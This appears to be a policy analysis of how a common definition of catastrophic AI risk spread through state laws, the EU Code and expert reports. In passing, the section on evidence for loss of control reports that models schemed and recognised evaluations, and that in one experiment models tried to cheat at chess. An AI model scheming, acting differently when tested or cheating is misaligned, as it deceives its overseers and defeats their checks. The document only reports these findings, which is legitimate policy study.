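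The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, repeals the original article and replaces it with a new one. The new article's definition of catastrophic risk matches California's, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, except in punctuation and how numbers are written. It has the same three exclusions, including the one for lawful activity of the federal government. New York's drafters had adapted the crime clause to local law in the original article, but in the new one they kept California's wording, "theft, including theft by false pretense", although New York's penal law generally calls that crime larceny.

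The new definition was broader than the old one in some ways and narrower in others. It named cyberattacks, added loss of control and lowered the casualty threshold. Gluck notes that it also dropped the requirement that the developer's activities be a substantial factor in harm by a human wrongdoer for that harm to count. But it covered fewer crimes. A model that, unprompted, burned down $2 billion worth of empty warehouses would have met the first definition, because arson requires intent. Arson is not one of the four crimes in the second, so the fire would count only if the model had also evaded someone's control or used a cyberattack.

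The changes mainly weakened what developers had to do about these risks. They removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

The people involved gave reasons for matching California's law, SB 53, as a whole, but said little about its list of risks. Hochul said New York's law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). Axios also reported that technology company lobbyists had negotiated changes to bring the bill closer to SB 53, arguing that state bills should be uniform. Gounardes told City & State New York that technology and venture capital interests had tried to "literally write their own AI safety laws". Bores said the sponsors had proved that SB 53 was "not the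 ceiling on AI safety".

None of the gains and losses that City & State New York describes concerns the categories. Loss of control seems to have entered New York's definition because it was in the text Hochul chose, not because anyone in Albany campaigned for it. New York's adoption of the category is therefore poor evidence that the state examined the danger itself and reached the same conclusion as California.

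### Illinois, Massachusetts and Michigan

Illinois moved faster. Its Senate used a floor amendment to replace the entire text of a pending bill, SB 315, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. The Senate passed the amended bill on 21 May 2026, and the General Assembly adopted it eight days later. CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers* describes the votes as nearly unanimous and the bill as modelled on the New York and California laws. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

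Other Illinois bills show clearer signs of copying than the risk definition does. *SB3312*, which has the same title as SB 315, would have created a public computing resource named ILCompute, and California's SB 53 includes a plan for one named CalCompute. A frontier safety law doesn't need a state-owned computing cluster, so the two legislatures are unlikely to have added one independently. Another Illinois bill shares 28 consecutive words with the findings in New York's amended law, in a passage about the "due care" that collective safety requires of developers.

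The Massachusetts and Michigan bills seem to come from different versions of this text. The Massachusetts bill includes loss of control, a threshold of 50 people and a $500 million revenue test for the companies it covers, all of which are in the final SB 53. The Michigan bill has no loss-of-control category, keeps the threshold at 100 and selects companies by what they spend on computing, much as the RAISE Act did before Hochul's rewrite. If each legislature had decided these points separately, we would expect more mixtures, such as loss of control with a threshold of 100. This suggests that legislators adopted a whole package without weighing each category, though there are too few bills to be sure.

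### Why the states wanted matching laws

A company that sells the same model in every state saves money if it can write one safety framework for all of them. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed New York's alignment with California as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy". But the wish for uniformity doesn't explain why states would match California in particular. New York's legislature had passed its bill first, and companies could in principle have asked California to copy it. California's version, SB 53, was already law, however, and imposed lighter duties. Since companies could favour SB 53 for either uniformity or lighter rules, the New York case can't show which mattered more to them.

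Legislators did not make their laws identical, even though doing so would have saved companies money. Illinois adopted the common definition but also requires an annual independent audit, which the other two states do not. New York kept its shorter reporting deadline and charges developers for the cost of its oversight office. The states agreed most closely on definitions, which sponsors could match while giving up little of what they wanted to achieve.

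Contact between sponsors probably helped too. CSIS reports that key state lawmakers "coordinated legislative efforts", but it does not say who met or what they agreed on. The shared phrases in the 2025 drafts are consistent with coordination, but drafters could also have taken them from bills they read online.

Another reason was the threat of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). On 11 December, President Trump signed an executive order that threatened to withhold federal funds from states whose AI laws conflicted with national policy. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. Supporters of preemption often argue that companies can't cope with fifty different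 sets of rules, so states with matching laws can resist it more easily. This motive is an inference. In public, Hochul and Pritzker complained instead that Washington was doing too little. Pritzker said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", the Daily Herald reported.

The three laws also allow for a future federal one. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) calls the relevant sections interoperability provisions. If a state agency decides that a federal law, regulation or guidance document is at least roughly as strict as the state's own requirement, a developer can declare that it will follow the federal rule. Following that rule then counts as complying with the state requirement, and breaking it also violates state law. In California and New York the provision covers only incident reports, while in Illinois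 it also covers safety frameworks and audits.

Morrison Foerster suggests that these provisions make courts less likely to find implied preemption, where a federal law displaces state rules even though Congress never said so. In New York, a federal rule qualifies only if its purpose is to assess, detect or mitigate "the catastrophic risk", so New York officials would judge federal reporting rules by a definition written in California. A federal rule about reporting discrimination by AI systems, for example, would not qualify, however strict it was.

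### Are the three laws a coordinated set?

The GW Regulatory Studies Center says the three laws form what "appears to be an intentionally coordinated set". In its account, California required transparency, New York added incident reporting and an oversight office, and Illinois added audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a client alert from the law firm Skadden, instead describes the Illinois law as part of an "emerging patchwork" of state rules. Both descriptions can be true because the laws share definitions but differ in several of the duties they impose.

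The legislative history suggests that the states did not plan for each to add a different requirement. California's law, SB 53, already had incident reporting. In the summer of 2025 it also contained an audit requirement, due to start in 2030, but Wiener dropped it under pressure from opponents. An early version of New York's RAISE Act had one as well. Illinois therefore succeeded with a provision that California and New York had both tried and dropped. New York's 72-hour deadline goes back to SB 1047 and survived because the sponsors fought the governor to keep it.

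There is good evidence that the states coordinated loosely, with each later state deliberately matching the earlier ones because it valued having the same rule. Hochul stated that aim plainly with the phrase "unified benchmark," and Dougherty describes the Illinois law as part of an effort to create a state-driven national standard. But nothing in the record shows that the three states agreed on a common text before California passed SB 53, and New York's sponsors spent the autumn of 2025 resisting California's text.

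### The definition in Congress

In June 2026 the state laws became the basis for federal proposals. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June called for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the three states' laws into federal law and then preempt the states. Two days later Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The GW Regulatory Studies Center describes it as an attempt to make the California, New York and Illinois rules federal law while preempting other state law.

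The draft would go beyond the state laws in some respects. Developers would have to tell the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models, about safety incidents and how they reduce risks. The Center would also license developers' auditors. Congress could still adopt the states' requirements for frameworks, reports and audits without adopting their list of dangers. For example, it could change the casualty threshold or leave out loss of control.

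## Did expert reports carry the list by citing each other?

Expert reports passed on category names and phrases, some of which appear in the opening findings of California's SB 53. They are a less likely source for the law's definition of catastrophic risk, most of which was already in SB 1047. The sentence about growing evidence of danger that SB 53's supporters quoted is based mainly on tests that three AI companies ran on their own models.

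A disputed risk can come to look settled even if nobody misquotes the expert report on it. Suppose a government asks a hundred experts about a danger, and they answer that the evidence is thin and that they disagree. A second panel summarises their work and lists the danger among several others. A legislator then cites the second panel and adds the danger to a list in a statute. That list can only include a danger or leave it out, so the experts' doubts are lost even though their authority still supports the listing.

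The chain starts with the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published that January and led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In June, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) summarised it for Governor Newsom. SB 53 followed in September, and a Carnegie Endowment study, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), advised California on putting the law into practice. The table shows what the writers took at each step and how they described the evidence.

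| Text | What the writers drew on | Their words about the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| International report, Jan 2025 | Existing research | "gradually emerging" |
| California report, section on current risks, June 2025 | The international report's categories and summary | "unclear but growing" |
| California report, section on recent changes | Company tests and two outside studies | "has grown" |
| Statement by SB 53's author, July 2025 | The California report | "growing evidence" |
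| SB 53's findings, Sept 2025 | The California report's phrases | "there is concern" |
| *Trust but Verify*, Nov 2026 | The California report's approach, and new incidents | "serious, documented concerns" |

### From the international panel to California

The British government commissioned the international report after hosting the Bletchley summit, and its AI Safety Institute provided the secretariat. The government calls the report a "synthesis of the existing literature", which means the experts assessed other people's findings. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) described research on general-purpose AI as "not yet settled science". The full report had 96 contributors, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN. They wrote that they still disagreed on several questions, both minor and major.

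These experts can't have originated the shared list, because governments had named biotechnology, cybersecurity and control at Bletchley before the panel began work. The panel had full discretion over the content and went beyond that list, also covering scams, bias, job losses, environmental damage and copyright infringement, among other harms.

Bommasani and colleagues wrote that they "build directly upon" the international report for their account of current risks. They adopted its three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (meaning risks from widespread use of AI, which differs from the EU's definition). They also repeated its distinction between established harms and risks with less certain evidence. The established harms were scams, fake intimate images, child sexual abuse material, bias, unreliable answers and privacy violations. The evidence was "unclear but growing"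 for large-scale effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control. Some experts thought these less certain risks were decades away, while others thought they could cause society-wide harm within months.

Legislators evidently chose the risks in SB 53 by how much harm each could do. If they had gone by the strength of the evidence, they would have covered fraud and bias before biological weapons. Their criterion is defensible, but they chose it themselves, and it was not one of the panel's findings.

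When Newsom signed the law, the Office of the Governor of California (2025) described the California report as based on an "empirical, science-based analysis" of frontier models' capabilities and risks. This overstates the empirical work in the risk sections, which include no original tests and rely on the international report and other people's results.

### What SB 53's drafters copied

SB 53 begins with findings that explain why the legislature acted. The text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), shows that the drafters worked directly from the California report. One finding repeats a 24-word sentence from the report about building a transparent "evidence environment". Another names whistleblower protections and public information sharing as "key instruments to increase transparency". In the report, Bommasani and colleagues had also listed third-party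 evaluations. The drafters cut that item, and Wiener also dropped the bill's audit requirement.

The finding about risk is a concern that advanced AI could cause catastrophe through "malicious uses and malfunctions", including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. "Malicious use" and "malfunctions" are the international panel's categories. The three examples appear in the same order in the California report's list of less certain risks, which also includes effects on jobs.

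Wiener was less cautious. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the July draft, quotes him as saying the California report had "emphasized the growing evidence for risk of severe harm". He quoted the report's words about hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but left out the word "unclear".

The committee's staff credited the three risk categories to the international report, but they took much of the wording from the California summary. The staff's text and the California summary both define loss of control as cases where "models operate in harmful ways without the direct control of a human overseer". They also list the same seven systemic risks in the same order and refer to "foundation models", where the international panel wrote "general-purpose AI". The staff cited pages of the international report too,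 so they had probably consulted both. Counting only their footnotes would miss the California report's role here.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk came from different sources than its findings did. The findings mention biological attacks, while the definition covers all CBRN weapons, as SB 1047 did in 2024, before either report came out. The definition's clause on evading control is also closer to New York's bill than to the California report.

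Loss of control, which SB 1047 did not list as a separate harm, is the only category the California report might have added. The timing fits, since the final report came out on 17 June 2025 and Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced the expanded SB 53 on 9 July. But Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January, and it already protected employees who disclosed "significant risks". If versions of the bill from before the report mentioned models evading control, the category did not come from the report.

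### Where the evidence on weapons and control came from

In his July announcement, Wiener quoted a sentence about CBRN weapons and loss of control from the California report. According to the report, evidence that AI models add to these risks "has grown, even since the release of the draft" in March 2025. Bommasani and colleagues had added paragraphs on the evidence after receiving more than 60 responses to the draft, some of which pointed to newer developments.

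The evidence in these paragraphs comes from seven documents. Most are system cards or model cards, in which a developer describes a model and the results of its safety tests.

| Document | Who produced it | What the California report took from it |
|---|---|---|
| Deep research system card, Feb 2025 | OpenAI | "Medium" risk for CBRN, cybersecurity and model autonomy |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card, Feb 2025 | Anthropic | The next model might well need stricter safeguards against CBRN misuse |
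| Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, 2025 | Google DeepMind | The model had passed an early warning level for help with cyberattacks |
| o3 and o4-mini system card, April 2025 | OpenAI | Models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats |
| Claude Opus 4 system card, May 2025 | Anthropic | The company added safeguards; the model could help users find nuclear-grade uranium |
| Virology Capabilities Test, 2025 | Outside researchers | o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists |
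| Study of models' awareness of tests, 2025 | Outside researchers | Models can often tell when someone is evaluating them |

The evidence is strongest for biological weapons, where an outside test broadly agreed with the companies' results. However, that test consisted of questions, and a model can answer questions about viruses without being able to guide a novice through the laboratory work. Anthropic added its safeguards because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed them. This was a sensible precaution, but it does not show that the model could help someone build a weapon.

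The evidence for loss of control is weaker. OpenAI's rating was for "model autonomy", which Bommasani and colleagues explain as the capacity to operate without human oversight. A model that spends a day repairing software on its own, as instructed, is autonomous but still under control. They also wrote that recent models had shown more scheming, in which a model behaves well in training and pursues other aims afterwards. Their only citation for this was the study about models recognising tests, which is a different behaviour, although their bibliography includes direct studies of scheming. They described the effects as "currently benign" and as a possible sign of future harm.

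The April and May system cards can show that the evidence had grown since the March draft, but the two from late February 2025 can't, because they predate it. Google's warning was about cyberattacks, which the quoted sentence does not mention.

The name of the weapons category also changed within the California report. Bommasani and colleagues wrote about "biological and chemical attacks" when summarising the international panel, but used CBRN, OpenAI and Anthropic's heading, in the section based on company tests. The uranium example is their only specific evidence on nuclear weapons, and they give none on radiological ones. CBRN is the standard grouping in weapons policy, but using it here made the evidence sound broader than it was.

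### Is the citation circular?

The international report came first, followed by California's and then Carnegie's. In the citations traced here, later reports cite earlier ones, so no two reports relied on each other. The more realistic worry is that several apparently separate reports rest on the same few company documents, and there is good evidence of this for biological weapons.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wanted a stronger federal law than SB 53, gave three reasons to worry about catastrophic risks. Developers had warned about their own models, the California report had found growing evidence, and several companies had recently reported higher biological risks. But the California report based its finding largely on company reports, including the one on Claude Opus 4. The group cited press coverage of the same model as further evidence.

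The international report's next edition relied on similar evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) pointed to companies that had released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. It also cited security analyses by AI companies on the use of AI in real cyberattacks.

The California committee's staff cited a wider mix of sources. For biological weapons, they cited a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. For chemical weapons, they cited researchers who altered a drug-design system to search for toxic molecules and got 40,000 candidates in six hours. Because that system was built for drug design, it is weak evidence about the general-purpose models SB 53 covers. On loss of control, they cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's system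 cards as well as outside experiments, including one in which models tried to cheat at chess. For their main claims about cyberattacks, they cited only the international report.

Reliance on companies matters because they have an interest in the results. They may understate dangers to avoid regulation or exaggerate them to make a product seem powerful. Bommasani and colleagues used the history of tobacco and oil companies to argue that governments should draw on industry's expertise but check its claims independently. Much of their own evidence on CBRN weapons and control still needed independent checking.

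SB 53 could also create a different kind of loop, in which the list shapes the evidence available to later reports. Large developers must assess the catastrophic risks that the statute defines and publish summaries of the results. Singer, who also co-wrote the California report, and colleagues see this as a way to ease the "evidence dilemma". The international report uses this term for the choice between acting early, perhaps with the wrong measures, and waiting until it is too late. But the new evidence will mostly concern dangers already on the list. A future panel might find many studies of models helping with cyberattacks and few of models manipulating voters, partly because California required companies to look for only the first. Academic research and the EU Code, which does cover manipulation, should reduce this bias.

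*Trust but Verify* also draws on new evidence. Its summary reports that models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. These incidents make the cyber category better supported than it was in early 2025, but they don't add support for the biological weapons category.

### The case for shared sources

The panels seem to have done nothing wrong by sharing sources. Two good reviews of a medicine will cite the same clinical trials. Before a model's release, its developer is often the only organisation able to test it thoroughly, so a panel that ignored system cards would miss some of the best information available. But it seems a mistake to count the panels' reports as independent confirmation. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for example, cites the 2026 international report and a UN scientific panel's preliminary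 report in the same note. Those two reports support a claim separately only where the panels used different evidence.

The international experts also revised their judgements. In October 2025 they published the *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (2025), because a yearly report could not keep pace with the technology. The update covered new challenges in biological risk, cybersecurity and the oversight of AI systems. The February 2026 edition had 1,451 references, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and included more evidence of real attacks using AI. This shows that the experts were following events, not just repeating their earlier conclusions. But on biological weapons the main new evidence was still the companies' own tests and decisions, so the long bibliography did not make the claims about that risk independent of the companies.

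California's law has no routine process for updating its list to reflect such revisions. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" in light of the scientific literature and other developments. That review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk. If a later panel found that one of the listed dangers was overstated, or that a serious one was missing, the list would stay the same until legislators amended it.

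## Did the same people write several of the texts?

Some of the same people worked on several of the texts, but mostly on expert reports and the EU Code, not on laws. Ten of the 13 people who led the drafting of the Code also had a named role in at least one of five other expert projects in 2025 and 2026. Yoshua Bengio had a role in four of those five. But governments had written down most of the shared list before any of these groups began work. The Code's leaders with the closest ties to earlier reports were also not in charge of identifying risks.

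### Who worked on what

The table uses only official lists. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) names the Code's 13 chairs and vice-chairs, and the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) names the same people in the same roles. The two columns for the international reports use the contributor lists in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* and the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues. The other roles come from the California report by Bommasani and colleagues, the European Commission's membership list for the Scientific Panel that advises it on the AI Act, and the writing and advisory groups listed in the Carnegie study *Trust but Verify*.

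| Person | EU Code, 2024–25 | International report, Jan 2025 | California report, June 2025 | International report, Feb 2026 | EU Scientific Panel, June 2026 | Carnegie study, Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair, technical mitigation | Chair | Reviewed draft | Chair | Member | – |
| Rishi Bommasani | Vice-chair, transparency and copyright | Writer | Lead writer | Writer | – | – |
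| Daniel Privitera | Vice-chair, technical mitigation | Lead writer | – | Special adviser to the chair | – | – |
| Markus Anderljung | Vice-chair, governance | – | Reviewed draft | Informal reviewer | Member | – |
| Marta Ziosi | Vice-chair, risk identification | – | – | – | – | Writer |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | – | – | Co-lead | Informal reviewer | – | Writer |
| Michael Chen | – | – | – | – | Member | Writer |
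| Scott Singer | – | – | Lead writer | Writer | – | Lead writer |
| Marietje Schaake | Chair, governance | Senior adviser | – | Senior adviser | – | – |
| Dawn Song | – | Senior adviser | Senior adviser | – | – | Adviser |
| Stephen Clare | – | – | – | Lead writer | – | Writer |
| Anka Reuel | Vice-chair, governance | – | Writer | – | – | – |
| Ian Klaus | – | – | Writer | – | – | Writer |
| Miles Brundage | – | – | Reviewed draft | Informal reviewer | Member | – |
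| Matthias Samwald | Chair, risk identification | – | – | – | Member | – |
| Céline Castets-Renard | Vice-chair, transparency and copyright | – | – | – | Member | – |

The two entries for Michael Chen could refer to different people, since the name is common. The Commission's page lists only names and nationalities, with biographies in a separate document. The page lists Chen as American, while the Carnegie contributor worked at the University of Oxford.

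Some contributors also had much larger roles than others. Bengio was one of 24 people who reviewed the California draft, whereas Bommasani and Singer were its lead writers. The 2026 international report names about 70 informal reviewers, and any list of AI policy specialists that long will overlap with others.

Samwald, Castets-Renard and Ziosi took on their other roles in the table only after the Code was finished. That leaves seven leaders of the Code whose work elsewhere could have affected it: Bengio, Bommasani, Privitera, Anderljung, Schaake, Reuel and Nuria Oliver, Spain's nominee to the international report's advisory panel. None of the seven belonged to the working group on identifying and assessing risks. Samwald chaired that group, with Ziosi and Alexander Zacherl as vice-chairs, and none of those three is listed as a contributor to the 2025 international report or the California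 report. Bengio or Privitera may still have influenced the list, because the Code's four groups worked closely together, but the list was not their main job.

Government officials could also spread ideas. According to a UK government notice about the *International AI Safety Report*, members of the report's advisory panel are expected to promote its findings in their own countries. The EU's nominee in the 2025 edition, Juha Heikkilä, worked at the European AI Office.

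### What the Code's first draft reveals

The Code's first draft, from November 2024, lists six risks: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, automated AI research and development, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. Its wording is much more clearly based on recital 110 than the final Code's. The weapons entry refers to "weapons development, design, acquisition, and use", the same odd order as in the recital and the earlier White House commitments. The final version puts design before development.

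Manipulation also seems to have developed from the recital's entry on disinformation that threatens "democratic values and human rights". The first draft repeats those words but lists persuasion and manipulation before disinformation. By July 2025, the drafters had removed disinformation and given manipulation its own definition. They could therefore have produced the list by editing an existing text, without relying on any member's own ideas.

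Shared authors may have brought a risk category with them into the Code, and manipulation is the best candidate. Bengio and Privitera were still working on the 2025 international report, which has a section on the manipulation of public opinion, when the Code's first draft came out. This overlap is far from proof, because AI-driven persuasion was a familiar worry by then and the AI Act already banned some manipulative uses of AI.

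The drafters did not keep two of the six risks on the fixed list. They moved automated AI research to the sources of risk, and discrimination to the examples for a developer's wider search. All 13 leaders signed the first draft, so it doesn't identify any leaders who wanted to keep either risk on the list. Outsiders may have influenced the change. The leaders had received nearly 430 submissions by November 2024, and the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reports input from more than 1,000 stakeholders.

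### Shared authors without a shared list, and the reverse

Bommasani and Reuel helped lead the EU Code, which lists manipulation as a risk, and helped write the California report, which came out about three weeks earlier. Even so, SB 53 and the later state laws leave manipulation out, as CSIS points out. The California group had no vote on SB 53, and Senator Wiener dropped the audit requirement even though the group supported third-party evaluations.

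Several texts include much of the list but have no known author from the table. The White House commitments, the G7 code and the Bletchley Declaration all came before the six projects. SB 1047 already covered CBRN weapons and cyberattacks when Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, the same month he asked for the California report. Experts can advise officials without being named as authors, so people in the table may still have influenced these texts. But the list could spread without the formal roles the table records.

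In one case the influence seems to have run from governments to experts. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 international report to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which the 2025 edition had covered. They cited the Bletchley Declaration's emphasis on misuse, control and cybersecurity, and they also wanted to avoid duplicating the work of a new UN scientific panel. The new scope is closer to the shared list, though it still includes effects on jobs and human autonomy.

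Governments also choose their experts. Newsom asked Cuéllar, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley to prepare the California report, and the Commission selected the Code's leaders from applicants. A government already worried about loss of control will tend to pick people who have studied it. The list's spread would then be partly a cause of the overlap, rather than a result of it.

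### Are they an epistemic community?

Experts can influence governments without drafting anything if enough of them give the same advice. The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to an issue of the journal *International Organization*, described an epistemic community as a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. An example would be atmospheric scientists who agreed that certain gases were destroying the ozone layer and pressed governments to ban them.

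The people in the table use much of the same vocabulary, and many know one another's work. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) credits Li, Cuéllar, Song, Schaake and Brundage, among others, with shaping the views behind it, and gives special thanks to Bengio. Clare and Singer worked on both the 2026 international report and the Carnegie study, and both texts use the term "evidence dilemma". They may have brought the term to the Carnegie study, although the Carnegie team could simply have read it in the published report.

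They agree much less on causes and policy. The contributors to the 2025 international report acknowledged major disagreements about risks and how to reduce them. In August 2024, *Fortune* published Bengio's argument for SB 1047 and Li's argument against it. The next year Li co-led the California report and Bengio reviewed its draft. People who disagree about whether a bill should pass can still agree on which dangers to study, but that isn't enough to meet Haas's definition.

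A community can also be influential without being fully united. Cross (2013), in *Rethinking Epistemic Communities*, argues that these communities vary in influence, partly because of their internal dynamics. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applies five of Cross's conditions for influence to AI experts. At least three seem to hold here: the issue is uncertain and prominent, the experts have access to decision-makers, and they work at an early or technical stage, such as drafting an appendix to the EU Code.

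The other two conditions are more doubtful. One is that the field has, among other things, respected quantitative data. In a foreword to the 2026 international report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, described "limited quantitative benchmarks and significant evidence gaps" in managing AI risk. The other is that the experts are credible and form a more united coalition than their competitors, and the dispute over SB 1047 counts against that.

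Haas's idea fits the AI safety field better than it fits everyone in the table. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues trace that field to a concern with existential risk and to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the ways of doing the most good. They say the field's ideas spread through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that the study found the field relies heavily on trust and reputation, and that a fairly small group has outsized influence on policy. But Schaake is a former member of the European Parliament and Cuéllar led the Carnegie Endowment, so findings about the safety field may not apply to them.

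### Funding and absences

The contributor lists give people's employers but not their funders. However, one large philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, does appear in them. It was called Open Philanthropy until 2025 and has long paid for work on AI risk. Its grantees include the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which the California report's list of reviewers gives as Anderljung's employer. Two of the Carnegie study's writers were also from GovAI. These ties link part of the network to one funder, but they don't show that it paid for any of the six projects or asked for particular risks to be included.

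Funding could still influence the list even if funders gave no instructions. If a foundation pays for many studies of biological weapons and few of discrimination, panels will find more experts on the first. To test this, one could compare which risks funded and unfunded contributors wanted to include. The EU Scientific Panel would be a practical place to start, because the European Commission expects its members to publish declarations of interest under the regulation that created the panel.

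The panel has few members from the Global South, partly because a legal rule from the European Commission (2025) reserved at least four-fifths of the seats for nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. According to the official list, 49 of the 60 members are nationals of those countries. Of the other 11, only Sahar Abdelnabi of Egypt and Zhijing Jin of China come from outside Europe, North America and Australia.

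The international reports involve people from more countries. Countries including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda nominated people to the advisory panel, but in 2026 the panel gave "technical feedback only". Of the 33 writers who worked under Bengio that year, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, seems to be the only one listed with an institution outside Europe and North America, though writers don't always come from the region where their employer is based.

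The narrower 2026 edition also dropped a section on the gap between countries in AI research. In his foreword, Vaishnaw wrote that safety in the Global South is closely tied to inclusion and the readiness of institutions, and called for fair access to computing power and data. More writers from the Global South might have kept the section, though the decision to focus on frontier risks would have made that difficult.

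### People who changed jobs

*Trust but Verify* records six job moves in its contributor notes. Cuéllar is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised the study while at the Foundation for American Innovation, is at OpenAI. Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Clare are at Coefficient Giving, and Ziosi has moved from Oxford to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. Chen works for California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports under SB 53.

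These moves can't explain SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, because all six people changed jobs after contributing to a study of how to apply the finished law. But a former contributor at a company might organise its risk assessments around the statute's categories, and one at a state agency might use them to sort incident reports. Cuéllar's move, which the study discloses, also raises a question of independence, because he helped write advice on applying a law that covers his present employer.

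Some people had moved into government institutes and companies earlier. Paul Christiano was a senior adviser to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* before joining the US AI Safety Institute, and Pascale Fung advised on it before joining Meta. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) lists Christiano and Geoffrey Irving among the influential researchers recruited by the American and British institutes. Both men could have brought ideas about which dangers to test for, but showing that they did would require comparing each institute's testing plans from before and after they arrived.

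### The EU Scientific Panel

The European Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). That was almost a year after the Code came out, so the panel had no part in writing the list. The panel helps enforce the Act by alerting the AI Office to systemic risks and advising on how to evaluate and classify models. Bengio, Anderljung, Samwald and Castets-Renard helped lead the Code's drafting and now sit on the panel.

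The panel may also raise risks that the Code's drafters moved off the fixed list. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, model monitoring, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. The last topic is close to automated AI research, which had its own entry in the Code's first draft. The panel can alert the AI Office to that danger without a change to the Code.

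### Is the circle too small?

Critics worry that a small, close-knit group has too much influence over AI policy and hears too little from outsiders. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk escaped some of academia's problems by building their own intellectual world, but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths too. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes that researchers document their work and publish the results of adversarial tests so that outsiders can challenge them. Kroet's *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code* reports that three members of the European Parliament from different parties asked the Commission how it was selecting the Code's chairs, and had received no answer by the time it announced the names.

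The usual reply is that few people have the necessary expertise. The leaders of the Code's safety chapter wrote in their statement on the Future of Life Institute site that the market for top experts willing to work in government is "extremely tight". They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and praised its British counterpart for hiring from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

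This is a good reply for testing models, because few people know how to find out whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, and many of them work for the companies that build the models. It is less convincing for deciding which dangers belong on a list. That also takes knowledge of public health, elections, infrastructure and discrimination law, which many more people have. The Commission found 60 experts for the Scientific Panel, even though it required independence from AI companies and allowed at most three people from any one country. Only four of the 60 had led work on the Code. Serving on a panel is probably easier to fit around another job than nine months of drafting, but the Commission evidently had more people to choose from than the 13 it picked in 2024.

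## What did the Seoul commitments of 2024 do to company risk lists?

The Seoul commitments probably led more companies to publish safety frameworks, but they did not specify which dangers to cover. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before the May 2024 summit. By March 2025, twelve companies had them. Nearly all the newcomers included biological weapons and most included cyberattacks, as the first three had. They agreed much less on whether to include loss of control and manipulation.

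### What the companies promised

Nine of the first 16 signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. Four more companies joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

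The UK and Republic of Korea governments announced the pledge on 21 May. Signatories had to publish a framework by the AI summit in France in February 2025, explaining how they would assess their models, at what point a severe risk would become intolerable, and what they would do if a model reached that point. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if nothing could bring its risk back below the threshold.

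The Seoul commitments do not include a list of severe risks. They mention cybersecurity only as an investment companies should make to stop thieves and insiders from taking unreleased model weights.

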